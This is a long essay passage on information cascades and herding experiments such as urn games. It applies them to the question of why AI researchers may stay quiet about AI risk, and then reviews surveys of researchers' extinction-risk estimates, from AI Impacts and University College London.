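If information cascades explain much of the silence about AI risk, people must be willing to act against their own evidence once enough other people have done the opposite. Economists have tested this on volunteers since the 1990s, mostly with urns containing two kinds of ball, so that the experimenter knows exactly what evidence each person has and can work out what a perfect reasoner would do with it.

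### Guessing the urn

The standard design comes from an experiment that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn and kept the result hidden. Six participants then took turns in random order. Each privately drew a ball, put it back, and guessed which urn it came from. Participants knew the earlier guesses but not which balls the others had drawn. A correct guess paid $2 and a wrong one paid nothing. Each group played 15 rounds.

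A ball points to the correct urn two times in three, which is close to the 70% accuracy of the tests in the example of experts. A cascade should again begin once one urn is two guesses ahead. The draws made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them, or 73%. In theory, a fifth of such cascades should settle on the wrong urn. Anderson and Holt did see some of these, in which participants whose own ball pointed to the right urn joined the others in guessing the wrong one.

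People might have copied one another in these experiments without reasoning as the theory supposes, so the support for the theory may be weaker than it looked. In this version of the game, someone who counts guesses and goes with the majority will behave the same way as someone who calculates probabilities. Urns with other contents can distinguish these two ways of guessing. Suppose urn A holds six light balls and one dark, and urn B holds five light and two dark. A light ball only slightly favours A, but a dark ball is twice as likely to come from B. A person who knows of two light draws and then draws a dark ball should guess B, which has a 58% chance of being right, although more light balls than dark have been drawn.

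Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether cascades come from careful updating of probabilities and found little sign that they do. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better.

Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker (2004) changed the game so that participants chose whether to get a signal, which in some versions cost money. In theory, only the first of the six participants should buy one. The second person's ball can at most cancel out what she learned from the first person's guess, leaving her at even odds, so it can't improve her chances. Everyone after her is in the same position. In practice, later participants bought far too many signals. Kübler and Weizsäcker concluded that participants learned from those ahead of them but failed to realise that those people had also learned from others.

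### How strong must the evidence be?

Most rounds of an urn game don't test the theory very hard, because a person's own ball usually agrees with the earlier guesses or is still the best guide. The rounds that test it better are those in which people could expect to earn more by guessing against their own ball. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments to see what people do in those rounds.

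He estimated the value of each choice from how often it would have been correct in the experiments. If, for example, 40 participants in one experiment drew a dark ball after hearing two guesses of "light", and the light urn was correct for 26 of them, then guessing "light" against their own ball would have been right 65% of the time. This method doesn't assume that the earlier participants reasoned well, so sensibly distrusting them doesn't count as a mistake.

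When contradicting their own signal was the better choice, participants followed it anyway more than half the time. On average, they contradicted it only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, whereas a perfect reasoner would do so whenever those odds were better than even. Weizsäcker (2008), an earlier version of the paper, reported that participants in these situations earned 53% of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

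Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) challenged the size of this effect in a comment of the same title. They collected 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, and about 95% of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's. They objected that his method treats chance results of the draws as features of the game. An experiment may repeat a situation only a few dozen times, so misleading balls can turn up unusually often. In four versions of the game, his method implied that the first person to guess, who has only her own ball to go on, should have guessed against it.

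They demonstrated the problem with simulated players who knew the true odds and sometimes made random mistakes, but had no special attachment to their own signals. Half of these players should contradict their signal when it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Under Weizsäcker's method, that chance seemed to have to reach about 66% before half of the error-prone players would contradict their signal, and about 56% for careful players. So his measure could have produced part of the stubbornness he found in real people.

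Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then recalculated the payoffs from the urns' true contents, which participants had been told, and used the data only to estimate how earlier players behaved.

| When contradicting one's own signal was the better choice | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that contradicted it | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of its being wrong at which half of the choices contradicted it | 68% | 61% |

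People still favoured their own evidence, but less strongly, needing odds of about 3 to 2 instead of 2 to 1 to go against it. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. By this measure, when participants should have followed others, they earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid, and when they should have followed their own signal, they earned 93%. The 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the best choice is right 70% of the time, tossing a coin earns 71% of what that choice would.

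FORRT's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, an entry in an online record of attempts to check published research, lists the outcome of this exchange as mixed. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues cite a third, still lower estimate from a large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the tendency to favour one's own signal had almost vanished. The bias appears in most of the pooled data, but its size depends a good deal on how one measures it.

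### What stubbornness does to a cascade

Whether people need odds of 2 to 1 or only 3 to 2 before they guess against their own ball can decide when a cascade starts. When a ball indicates the correct urn two times in three, a lead of two guesses makes the odds exactly 2 to 1 against a person who holds the opposite ball. Someone who needs more than that will still follow her own ball, and the next person will learn from her guess. If everyone behaved this way and knew that the others did too, a cascade would need a lead of three. It would then take an average of seven guesses to start, compared with between three and four for a lead of two, and would settle on the wrong urn 11% of the time instead of 20%. If people need only 3 to 2, a lead of two is enough, as in the original theory.

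People also vary, and many sometimes follow their own signal even when most others would give it up. In the earlier example, experts' tests are right 70% of the time and the first two experts have dismissed the risk. Suppose that, in line with the reanalysis, later experts with worrying tests copy them 60% of the time and report their own result the other 40%, while those with reassuring tests always dismiss the risk. The chance that the next expert reports a worrying result is then 28% if the risk is serious (70% × 40%), but only 12% if it isn't (30% × 40%). Mistaken agreement is therefore more likely to break than correct agreement.

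Listeners who understand this learn something from each speaker. A third dismissal is weak evidence that the risk is not serious, because many experts would have dismissed it anyway. A warning at that point can come only from someone whose own test was worrying, so it is as informative as the test result itself. In this example, one dissenter cancels out about four people who agree.

Economists ran the urn game with lines of 20 and 40 people and signals that were right either five or six times in nine, and cascades behaved in much this way. A cascade would form, someone would contradict it, and a new one would form, sometimes on the other urn. Cascades that had lasted longer were less likely to break, and the groups tended to correct their mistakes. Anderson and Holt's lines of six were too short to show much of this.

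Pure cascades should therefore be weaker and shorter than the original theory predicts. If two in five researchers with worrying evidence spoke up regardless of their colleagues, a large field could not stay uniformly calm for years while most of its members had such evidence. Something else must help explain lasting, near-complete silence, such as a penalty for speaking up or a lack of worrying evidence.

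### Evidence that nobody has to infer

People might reasonably discount other people's guesses, because a guess is an imperfect clue to the ball the person drew, and that person may have been careless. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon et al. (2026) removed this reason by having the experimenter tell participants exactly what their partners had drawn. A ball drawn by the partner still moved participants' guesses 87% less than an identical ball they had drawn themselves.

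Talking with the partner after learning the draws narrowed the gap to 46%. In a second experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's information 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched. Conlon et al. conclude that people treat other people's signals as inherently less informative than their own, even when those signals are communicated clearly.

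Publishing test results along with verdicts might therefore help less than the cascade model suggests, because readers might give a published result much less weight than one from their own laboratory. Someone who has watched an AI system deceive its users may be far more alarmed than a colleague who learned the same facts by reading about them.

But people sometimes prefer other people's guesses to evidence of their own. In another experiment, participants chose between getting a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. In theory, people should begin to prefer the guesses from fourth place in line, but most already chose them in third. If signals are right two times in three, a person who sees two earlier guesses can follow them when they agree and toss a coin when they don't. She will be right two-thirds of the time, the same as with her own signal, and any mistakes by the first two make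 the guesses less reliable. The experimenters attribute the early switch partly to people not anticipating that the two guesses might conflict. People may therefore overvalue others' guesses when choosing which information to get, yet still rely too much on their own signal once they have one.

Most participants in these experiments were students, and experts might do better. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) compared students with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Over more than 1,500 decisions, the professionals were better at judging how informative the earlier guesses were. The students' choices depended on whether the game involved gains or losses, but the professionals' choices did not. Traders have years of practice at inferring what others know from their actions, and they soon learn from prices whether they were right. AI researchers judging the chance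 of a catastrophe have had no such practice.

### Counting copies as evidence

The experiments so far suggest that people learn too little from others, but people can also learn too much, by mistaking several copies of one opinion for several independent opinions. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested this in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* with a task in which copying is easy to detect. Each participant saw a private number and had to enter the sum of that number and the private numbers of everyone before her.

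When people take turns one at a time, each should add their own number to the last entry. If the first person's number is 5, she enters 5. If the second person's is 3, he enters 8. A third person whose number is −2 should enter 6, because the 8 already includes the 5. If she adds both earlier entries to her own number, she will enter 11, counting the first person's number twice. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that 75% of participants used the correct method. The other 25% neglected the repetition, which led to too much imitation and mild losses.

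In a second version, four people entered their sums at the same time in each period, and the correct method became much less obvious. If the first four numbers add up to 10, each person in the second group should enter 10 plus her own number. If the second group's own numbers add up to 4, their entries will total 44, which counts the original 10 four times. Someone in the third group should therefore add up the second group's entries, subtract the first group's total three times to get 14, and then add her own number. If she adds all eight earlier entries instead, she starts from 54 rather than 14. Few participants subtracted as they should have, and the overcounting was much worse than when people entered their sums one at a time.

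Expert opinion spreads more like the second version than the first. Several colleagues may form a view of AI risk after hearing the same senior researcher, and a student who hears all of them has to work out how much of their agreement comes from that one person.

The tendency to favour one's own evidence counteracts the tendency to overcount copied opinions, but the two needn't cancel out. An expert with a worrying test might give each colleague's dismissal half the weight of her own result, but treat every dismissal as independent. After two dismissals she is at even odds and follows her own test, unlike the expert in the original model. After ten, she counts the equivalent of five reassuring tests against her one, and is about 97% sure that the risk isn't serious. If only the first two dismissals reflected real tests, she should be 70% sure. A field of such people would be slower to reach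 a false consensus, but then much harder to talk out of it. That fits a lasting consensus better than the theory's fragile cascades do, although it is only an illustration, and nobody tested both tendencies in one experiment.

### Paying people to agree

The urn game rewards people for being right. Reputational herding concerns people who gain from looking right, and experimenters have studied this less often.

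Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, kept the urns but changed how participants were paid. In one version, everyone earned money if the majority of the group guessed correctly. This gives each person a reason to reveal her own signal, since her guess affects the result only when the others are evenly divided, and then her own ball should decide it. Cascades became less common. In another version, participants earned money for agreeing with the majority, to represent proceedings in which people have an incentive to make their reports match, and substantial cascades formed.

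People will evidently set aside their own evidence when paid to conform, and share it when paid for the group's success. But the experimenters set the reward for agreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether real observers reward agreement the way observers do in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

Debrah Meloso, Salvatore Nunnari and Marco Ottaviani ran an experiment closer to the theory. They studied reputational cheap talk, their term for reports by experts who want to seem well informed and face no direct penalty for lying. One participant received private information about an uncertain event and sent a message about it. Another saw the message and the outcome, and judged how well informed the sender was. Senders often misreported, even when honesty could have served them just as well. They were more honest when the two possible outcomes were closer to equally likely, as the theory predicts.

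If this carries over to AI, a worry about a 5% risk should be among the hardest to report. The evaluators had trouble working out when senders were misreporting, so they would not have reliably noticed an expert concealing a worry. The experiment had only one sender at a time, so it could not test whether people go along with their colleagues to share the blame for a mistake.

Concern for reputation can also lead people to stick with their own evidence. Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*, a blog post about Weizsäcker's paper, suggests that copying others signals little confidence in one's own information and analysis, so people who want to impress may rely too much on their own clues. A reader replied that simple suspicion was a more likely explanation, and that people may just value other people's information half as much as their own. Conlon et al.'s results support the reader in one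 respect, because participants undervalued their partners' draws even when the partner had made no judgement to copy.

### How an urn differs from a forecast

Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, considers the urn game a clear case for the cascade model because one answer is objectively correct. He contrasts it with choosing a soft drink, where the best choice differs from person to person. AI risk involves both kinds of question. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe has a correct answer, but whether a 5% chance should worry people depends partly on their values. Two experts with identical evidence and estimates could still say different things.

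Participants in the laboratory also know how reliable everyone's evidence is. In the standard game they don't need the exact figure, because they can decide by counting the balls that favour each option, but they do need to know that all the signals are equally reliable. An AI researcher has no comparable assurance about a colleague's intuition, a failed experiment or a theoretical argument, and may have only a vague idea of how far to trust her own evidence.

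The urn experiments also simplify matters by making each participant's evidence independent. Each participant draws separately and the ball goes back in the urn, so two people who draw light balls have twice as much evidence as one. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same chatbots, so their private evidence overlaps even before they start listening to each other. They could all trust their own judgement and still make the same mistake.

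Participants in an urn game also soon find out which urn it was, and over 15 rounds they can learn how far to trust the others' guesses. Experts who forecast catastrophe from advanced AI get no such feedback. It is hard to know whether this makes them more or less likely to follow their colleagues, since an expert may never find out that her colleagues' confidence has little basis, or that her own does.

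Probably the most important difference is that every participant in the standard game privately draws a ball. Many AI researchers have never run a test or studied an argument that bears on extinction, so they have no private signal to overweight. The laboratory evidence of stubbornness applies best to researchers who have seen something alarming for themselves. Those who have seen nothing either way have only other people's opinions to go on, and they could adopt their seniors' calm without setting aside any evidence.

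## Do models of people deciding in turn fit talk about AI risk?

In an urn game, each player guesses once, in a set order, between two answers, and everyone's evidence is equally good. But AI researchers can speak whenever and as often as they like, can give probabilities and reasons, and differ greatly in what they have seen. Economists have changed the cascade model's rules one at a time to find out which results survive. For AI risk, the first rule to change is how likely a danger must be before someone warns of it, because few people would want everyone to stay silent until the chance of extinction passed 50%.

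### When a small risk deserves a warning

Suppose the experts in a field initially give a serious risk a 10% chance, and all of them think a 5% chance is enough to justify a warning. Each expert's private test is right 70% of the time, as before. The experts take turns either warning or saying nothing, and everyone knows whose turn it was.

| What the expert has heard | Own test | Chance that the risk is serious | Response |
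|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Worrying | 21% | Warns |
| Nothing yet | Reassuring | 4.5% | Stays silent |
| One warning | Worrying | 38% | Warns |
| One warning | Reassuring | 10% | Warns |
| One silence | Worrying | 10% | Warns |
| One silence | Reassuring | 2% | Stays silent |
| Two silences | Worrying | 4.5% | Stays silent |
| Two silences | Reassuring | 0.9% | Stays silent |

If the first expert warns, a second expert with a reassuring test is back at 10%, twice the level at which he would speak, so he warns too, and so does everyone after him. Silence takes longer to establish. If the first expert says nothing and the second has a worrying test, the second warns. That warning cancels out the first expert's silence and leaves the third in the same position as the first. An expert keeps quiet regardless of her own test only after two silences in a row.

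If the risk is serious, the first two tests are both reassuring 9% of the time. Another 21% of the time, a reassuring test is followed by a worrying one, which returns the field to its starting point. Leaving out those restarts, the field falls silent in 9 of every 79 cases, about 11%. If the risk is not serious, the first test is worrying 30% of the time, and the field again returns to its starting point 21% of the time. It therefore ends in alarm in 30 of every 79 cases, about 38%.

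Overall, the field falls silent 57% of the time, and 98% of those silences are justified because the risk was not serious. Mistaken alarm is about thirty times as common as mistaken silence. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, describe a similar asymmetry among investors. A risky project looks worth backing before anyone has evidence about it, so one investment brings in everyone else, but it takes two refusals to put everyone off.

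The silence is also easier to break than a run of warnings. After two silences, an expert whose worrying test was right 73% of the time, barely better than her colleagues' tests, would put the chance above 5% and speak. After one warning, an expert would stay quiet only if she had a reassuring test that was right at least 84% of the time.

By 2016, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell had all publicly warned about AI risk. If other researchers had thought these warnings as well founded as their own evidence, those with worrying results should have begun to speak. Most researchers still wrote nothing about it. They may have thought the warnings poorly founded, set a higher standard for speaking, or had no worrying results.

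Experts may also have had something to lose by speaking. Suppose they still think a 5% chance deserves a warning, but speak only at 15% because of the trouble it would bring them. One silence can now silence the field, while alarm takes two warnings in a row. The two error rates swap, so the field falls silent 38% of the time when the risk is serious and ends in alarm 11% of the time when it isn't. After one silence, an expert with a worrying test puts the chance at 10% and says nothing, though she thinks 5% deserves a warning. If experts speak only at 25%, nobody ever warns, because a worrying test raises the first expert's estimate only to 21%.

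### Saying how worried you are

In a cascade, people's evidence stays private because a yes or a no doesn't show how close the decision was. If the experts in the example gave probabilities instead, everyone could tell what each test had shown. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that a group eventually learns the truth if any change in a person's belief, however small, changes what they do.

People rarely express their beliefs so finely. The economist In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that mistaken cascades become possible again when the list of choices is finite, because at least one choice will suit a whole range of beliefs. A researcher who calls the risk "low" or "a few per cent" is choosing from a short list. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, in *Do many possible action choices render cascades unimportant?*, conclude that cascades can matter even with more than 20 choices, depending on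 how accurate people's signals are. Adding an option can even make things worse if it is an attractive compromise that everyone settles on before using their own evidence. "More research is needed" might be such an option in a debate about AI.

Chari and Kehoe let investors put in any amount and found that mistaken herds of investing disappeared, but mistaken herds of not investing remained. Investors below a certain level of confidence put in nothing, so others can't tell who nearly invested and who never considered it. Silence about AI risk is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who warns can give a probability, such as 10% or 50%, but others can't tell whether one who says nothing privately thinks it is 0.1% or 4.5%. Giving probabilities in public therefore corrects mistaken alarm more readily than mistaken silence.

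Experts can also explain their reasons. When Chari and Kehoe let the investors in their model send each other messages, the investors had no reason to lie, and herds could end. Herding returned when early investors earned more than late ones, because someone with good news could then gain by reporting bad news. A researcher gets little such advantage from keeping a worry to herself, although a company racing its rivals might.

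Even honest conversation may not correct a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often don't pass on all their reasons, especially those they got from somebody else, and that the cascade can then last indefinitely. Asking for reasons also takes effort, so a student may adopt a senior colleague's opinion that seems well informed rather than ask what it rests on.

### Choosing when to speak

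Chari and Kehoe replied to critics of the cascade model that mistaken herds of both kinds return when people can choose when to act, even if they can also choose how much to invest. In their version, one person receives a private signal in each period, and delay costs everyone part of the return. Uninformed people wait at first, because they may learn something from the next informed person. Once an informed person invests, the uninformed all decide that they would lose more by waiting longer than they could gain from new information, so they invest at once on the strength of one signal. Nobody else learns from later signals, because the people who receive them have already invested.

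This depends on the decision being final. An investor in their model can't take the money back, but a researcher can withdraw a warning with some embarrassment. A burst of alarm among researchers should therefore be easier to reverse than a rush to invest.

People may also differ in how good their evidence is. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model in which each person knows the quality of their own evidence but not anyone else's. After a long quiet period, the best-informed person acts first and everyone else immediately copies that person, so the sudden rush rests on one person's evidence.

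Some researchers could be silent because they are waiting to learn more, even if they don't fear blame. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10% chance might say nothing this year because she expects to know more next year, particularly if she thinks others are about to speak. She would admit her worry if someone asked. If many people reason like this, each waits for the others to share their evidence, which leaves less time to prepare.

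Concern for other people works against this delay. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, imagine a hundred investors who care as much about one another's returns as about their own. Several of the early investors would act on their own signals even when copying others looked more profitable, because their choices would inform everyone after them. A researcher who fears for humanity presumably cares about other people, so she has a similar reason to report a worrying result even if she now thinks it was probably misleading.

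### When nobody sees those who stay silent

In the worked example, everyone notices when an expert stays silent on her turn, but in real life researchers hear the warnings and seldom learn who considered giving one and decided against it. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, studied a case where people see only how many others have taken one of two actions, and don't know their own place in line. They found that a cascade can form only on the action that people can see.

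Suppose every expert with a worrying test result kept quiet as long as she had heard no warnings. Nobody would ever warn, whether or not the risk was serious, so the absence of warnings would not be evidence either way, and each expert should trust her own result. By this reasoning, researchers could fall into a cascade of alarm but never of silence.

People who have some idea of their place in line can reason differently. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that someone who is probably late and has seen few others act can infer that many people considered acting and decided against it. Cascades can then form toward either acting or not acting. A researcher who entered AI in 2015 knew that the field was about sixty years old and that thousands of people had had time to raise the alarm.

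Volunteers in a laboratory experiment inferred a lot from others' inaction, even when they didn't know their own place in the order. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck gave people signals that were right 70% of the time and told them only how many earlier players had invested. In groups of 10 and 19, those who saw that nobody had invested usually declined to invest, although theory predicted that they would follow their own signals. Players invested no more than 40% of the time, while theory predicted almost 60%.

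Experiments usually find that people cling to their own evidence. Cavatorta and colleagues found this too when players with bad signals saw that many others had invested, but players who saw no investments at all gave their own evidence too little weight. The effect was weaker in groups of three. If researchers behave like the players in the larger groups, hearing no warnings could lead them to drop a worry that they would keep if a colleague explicitly dismissed it. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that silence spreads by inference, although a game played for small payments is very different from a career in science.

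### Stronger evidence and second thoughts

In the worked example, no expert has much better evidence than the others. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that a group can settle on the wrong answer only if there is a limit to how strong private signals can be.

Even without such a limit, a mistaken consensus may last a very long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that the average time a group takes to settle on the right answer can be infinite if very strong signals are rare enough. They add that nobody can tell by observation whether such signals are extremely rare or don't exist. For AI risk, the first conclusive signal might be a catastrophe.

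People may also ignore strong evidence because they don't know how much others know. In one model that Bikhchandani and colleagues cite, people may conform because they worry about the worst case. Someone who follows the crowd at worst wastes her own evidence, while someone who breaks away may be contradicting people who know far more. A newcomer who assumes that eminent colleagues have an answer she hasn't heard is in a similar position.

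The cascade model and reputational herding predict different reactions to a person who breaks away. In the cascade model, people care only about being right, so dissent suggests that the dissenter has unusually good evidence, and others may follow her. In Scharfstein and Stein's model of reputational herding, disagreement makes her look less able. How colleagues treated people who warned early about AI risk is therefore a better test of the two theories than the number of people who kept quiet.

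Researchers can also change their minds in public as evidence accumulates. Suppose the field in the example has fallen silent, and each expert then runs a second, independent test. An expert with two worrying results puts the chance that the risk is serious at 10% and warns. If the risk is serious, 49% of the later experts will get two worrying results, compared with 9% if it isn't. The silence would therefore soon end, and the number of warnings would show whether the risk is serious.

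But the experts may not run the second test. After two experts have stayed silent, one more result can't change what an expert without worrying evidence would say, so she has little reason to run the test. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models in which people stop gathering evidence if it takes even a little effort. ChatGPT may have made a difference partly because it gave every researcher some new evidence for almost no effort.

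Further evidence doesn't always produce agreement. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) allows people to want different things and shows that a group can remain split for good, with nobody learning anything decisive from the others' choices. This can happen when the same evidence pushes people in opposite directions. A sign that AI will soon be very powerful might lead one researcher to join a leading laboratory and another to campaign against it, so the number who join would be a poor guide to what researchers had learned.

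### How hidden worry produces sincere calm

Experts in a cascade say what they believe, whatever order they speak in. The model can therefore explain why researchers became calm, but not why someone who was still worried would hide it.

Neill distinguishes informational from reputational cascades by what people want from others. In the first, people use others' choices to find the right answer. In the second, they want approval or fear disapproval, and may therefore act against their private preferences. The penalty can range from a disapproving look to death. Neill adds that many people follow what they take to be the majority even when nobody would punish them for differing.

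Numbers also matter differently in the two cases. In an informational cascade, each earlier choice counts as evidence, so enough of them will outweigh an expert's own evidence. Where approval is at stake and there is no strong norm, Neill expects people to respond to the share of others who hold a view, and some to keep dissenting however large the group becomes. Ten independent warnings in a field of ten thousand could therefore matter a great deal to someone looking for evidence but hardly at all to someone who fears standing out.

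One kind of cascade can start the other. Neill gives the example of a person who drinks Pepsi because others do and assumes that they like it, when those people were only copying someone else. Most people can end up choosing the drink they like less.

Suppose that the first two experts in the worked example both get worrying results and keep quiet to protect their reputations. The third expert also gets a worrying result, but she assumes that the others would have warned if theirs had been worrying. She therefore treats their silence as two reassuring results, puts the chance at 4.5% and says nothing. Everyone after her makes the same mistake, so thousands of experts are sincerely calm because the first two were afraid to speak.

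They would be less likely to make this mistake if they knew how often fear kept worried experts quiet. If everyone knew that half of all worried experts kept quiet, one silence would lower the chance only from 10% to 7.8%, and it would take six silences in a row to quiet an expert with a worrying test result.

Sincere calm can then make concealment more attractive, because a worried expert who speaks has to contradict more colleagues than before.

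In a field that reached this state, a few people would be hiding their worry and many would no longer be worried. Private questioning would find only slightly more concern than people showed in public, even though fear of speaking had caused the silence. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that trading records can't distinguish informational from reputational herding among investors, mainly because nobody knows what the investors privately expected. Anonymous surveys provide some of this information about AI researchers.

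## What AI researchers say in surveys

Confidential surveys are the best available evidence of what AI researchers believe privately. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its staff survey people who have published at leading AI conferences and report the answers without names, so researchers can admit worries with little risk of ridicule.

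### The AI Impacts surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave probabilities to five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad", for which the survey gave human extinction as an example.

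Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Some respondents, chosen at random, get a version about people being unable to control advanced AI. In 2023, others got a version limited to the next 100 years. The table's figures up to 2023 come mostly from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace explains and defends her methods.

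| Survey | Respondents | Share of those invited who replied | Median chance of extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5%, or 10% for loss of control |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5%, or 10% for loss of control |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | 10% |

The medians for loss of control show how rough these answers are. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave higher figures, presumably because it brought a specific scenario to mind. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent across different wordings, and calls them rough estimates.

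A minority of high answers pulls the mean well above the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023, the 1,321 people who answered the general version of the question about extinction risk gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) has the full results.

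AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech site SMARTmania reported a mean of 18% and a median of 10% from 1,489 answers, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

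The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this probably overstates the change. Because people tend to give round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of answers change. The mean rose much less. The 1,489 answers come from nearly the whole sample, so they may combine several versions of the question, including the one about losing control.

An Anthropic researcher made headlines in September 2026 by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Half of the researchers who answered an AI Impacts survey 21 months earlier had given a figure about as high, but his claim was considerably stronger, because their figures had no ten-year limit and covered outcomes besides extinction.

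### Did worried people answer more often?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey didn't reply, and the results would be misleading if researchers worried about AI were much more likely to reply. To try to prevent this, AI Impacts wrote individually to around 20,000 authors, described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, sent many reminders and paid respondents, typically $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

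Grace's best evidence that the headline figure didn't come from a few committed campaigners is the answers of people with little interest in the subject. Those who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

Some smaller biases remain. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense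 of present problems.

Suppose, pessimistically, that researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to reply as the others. If they made up 40% of respondents, they would be about 18% of the field. Even if nobody who ignored the 2023 invitation held this view, roughly a thousand published AI researchers who replied did. Non-response could therefore make the view look more common than it is, but it could hardly account for all the researchers who reported it.

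The choice of sample can greatly affect survey results. People who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard on the existential risk of AI answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has more reason to expect extreme outcomes, good or bad.

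It is also unclear what people mean by 5%. Karger and colleagues found that one group gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that such confusion couldn't explain the many answers above 10%. She is probably right about the higher answers, but someone who wrote 5% might not stand by it after comparing it with the chance of dying in a plane crash.

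Grace also admits it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts' questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote about other disasters. AI researchers often tell her they worry more about other things than about extinction.

### Only 3% name it as their main worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 researchers who had written recent AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 of the replies. The questions included an open-ended one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand, sometimes placing an answer in two or three.

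Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and another 4.0% concerned alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want and stay under their control). Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but feared what people would do with much stupider systems. 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

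The UCL question allowed one worry per person, so it can't show how many people had a second. Its results can therefore be consistent with AI Impacts', although Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers her own question with "Our survey suggests not". Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 10% chance and is certain that criminals already use AI for fraud. If she has to name one worry, she may well choose fraud, because she sees it every day and might be able to do something about it. AI Impacts would count her among the people who see a substantial chance of catastrophe, while UCL would count her among the 97% who mentioned something else.

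Researchers had so many worries to choose from that even the most common attracted only about one in ten of them. Existential risk got about a third as many mentions as malicious use, and that comparison is a better guide to its relative importance than the 3% figure alone. Karanam adds that more researchers worried about controlling future AI than about existential risk. Because the categories overlap, existential risk, alignment and control, and human disempowerment together account for at most 8.4% of the answers.

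Still, 10% is a very large chance of losing everything, and one might expect more of the people who believe in it to mention it first. The UCL figure suggests that many researchers who would give such a probability when asked otherwise think little about the risk. By Huw Price's aviation standard, they are not taking their own numbers seriously enough. A high probability on a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that a researcher is very worried.

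O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach, arguing that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for anyone who would frame the risks differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They have a point about special knowledge, since skill at training neural networks doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation. But a survey can show what experts privately believe even if those beliefs are inaccurate. Grace says people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that even uncertain guesses are enough to disprove this.

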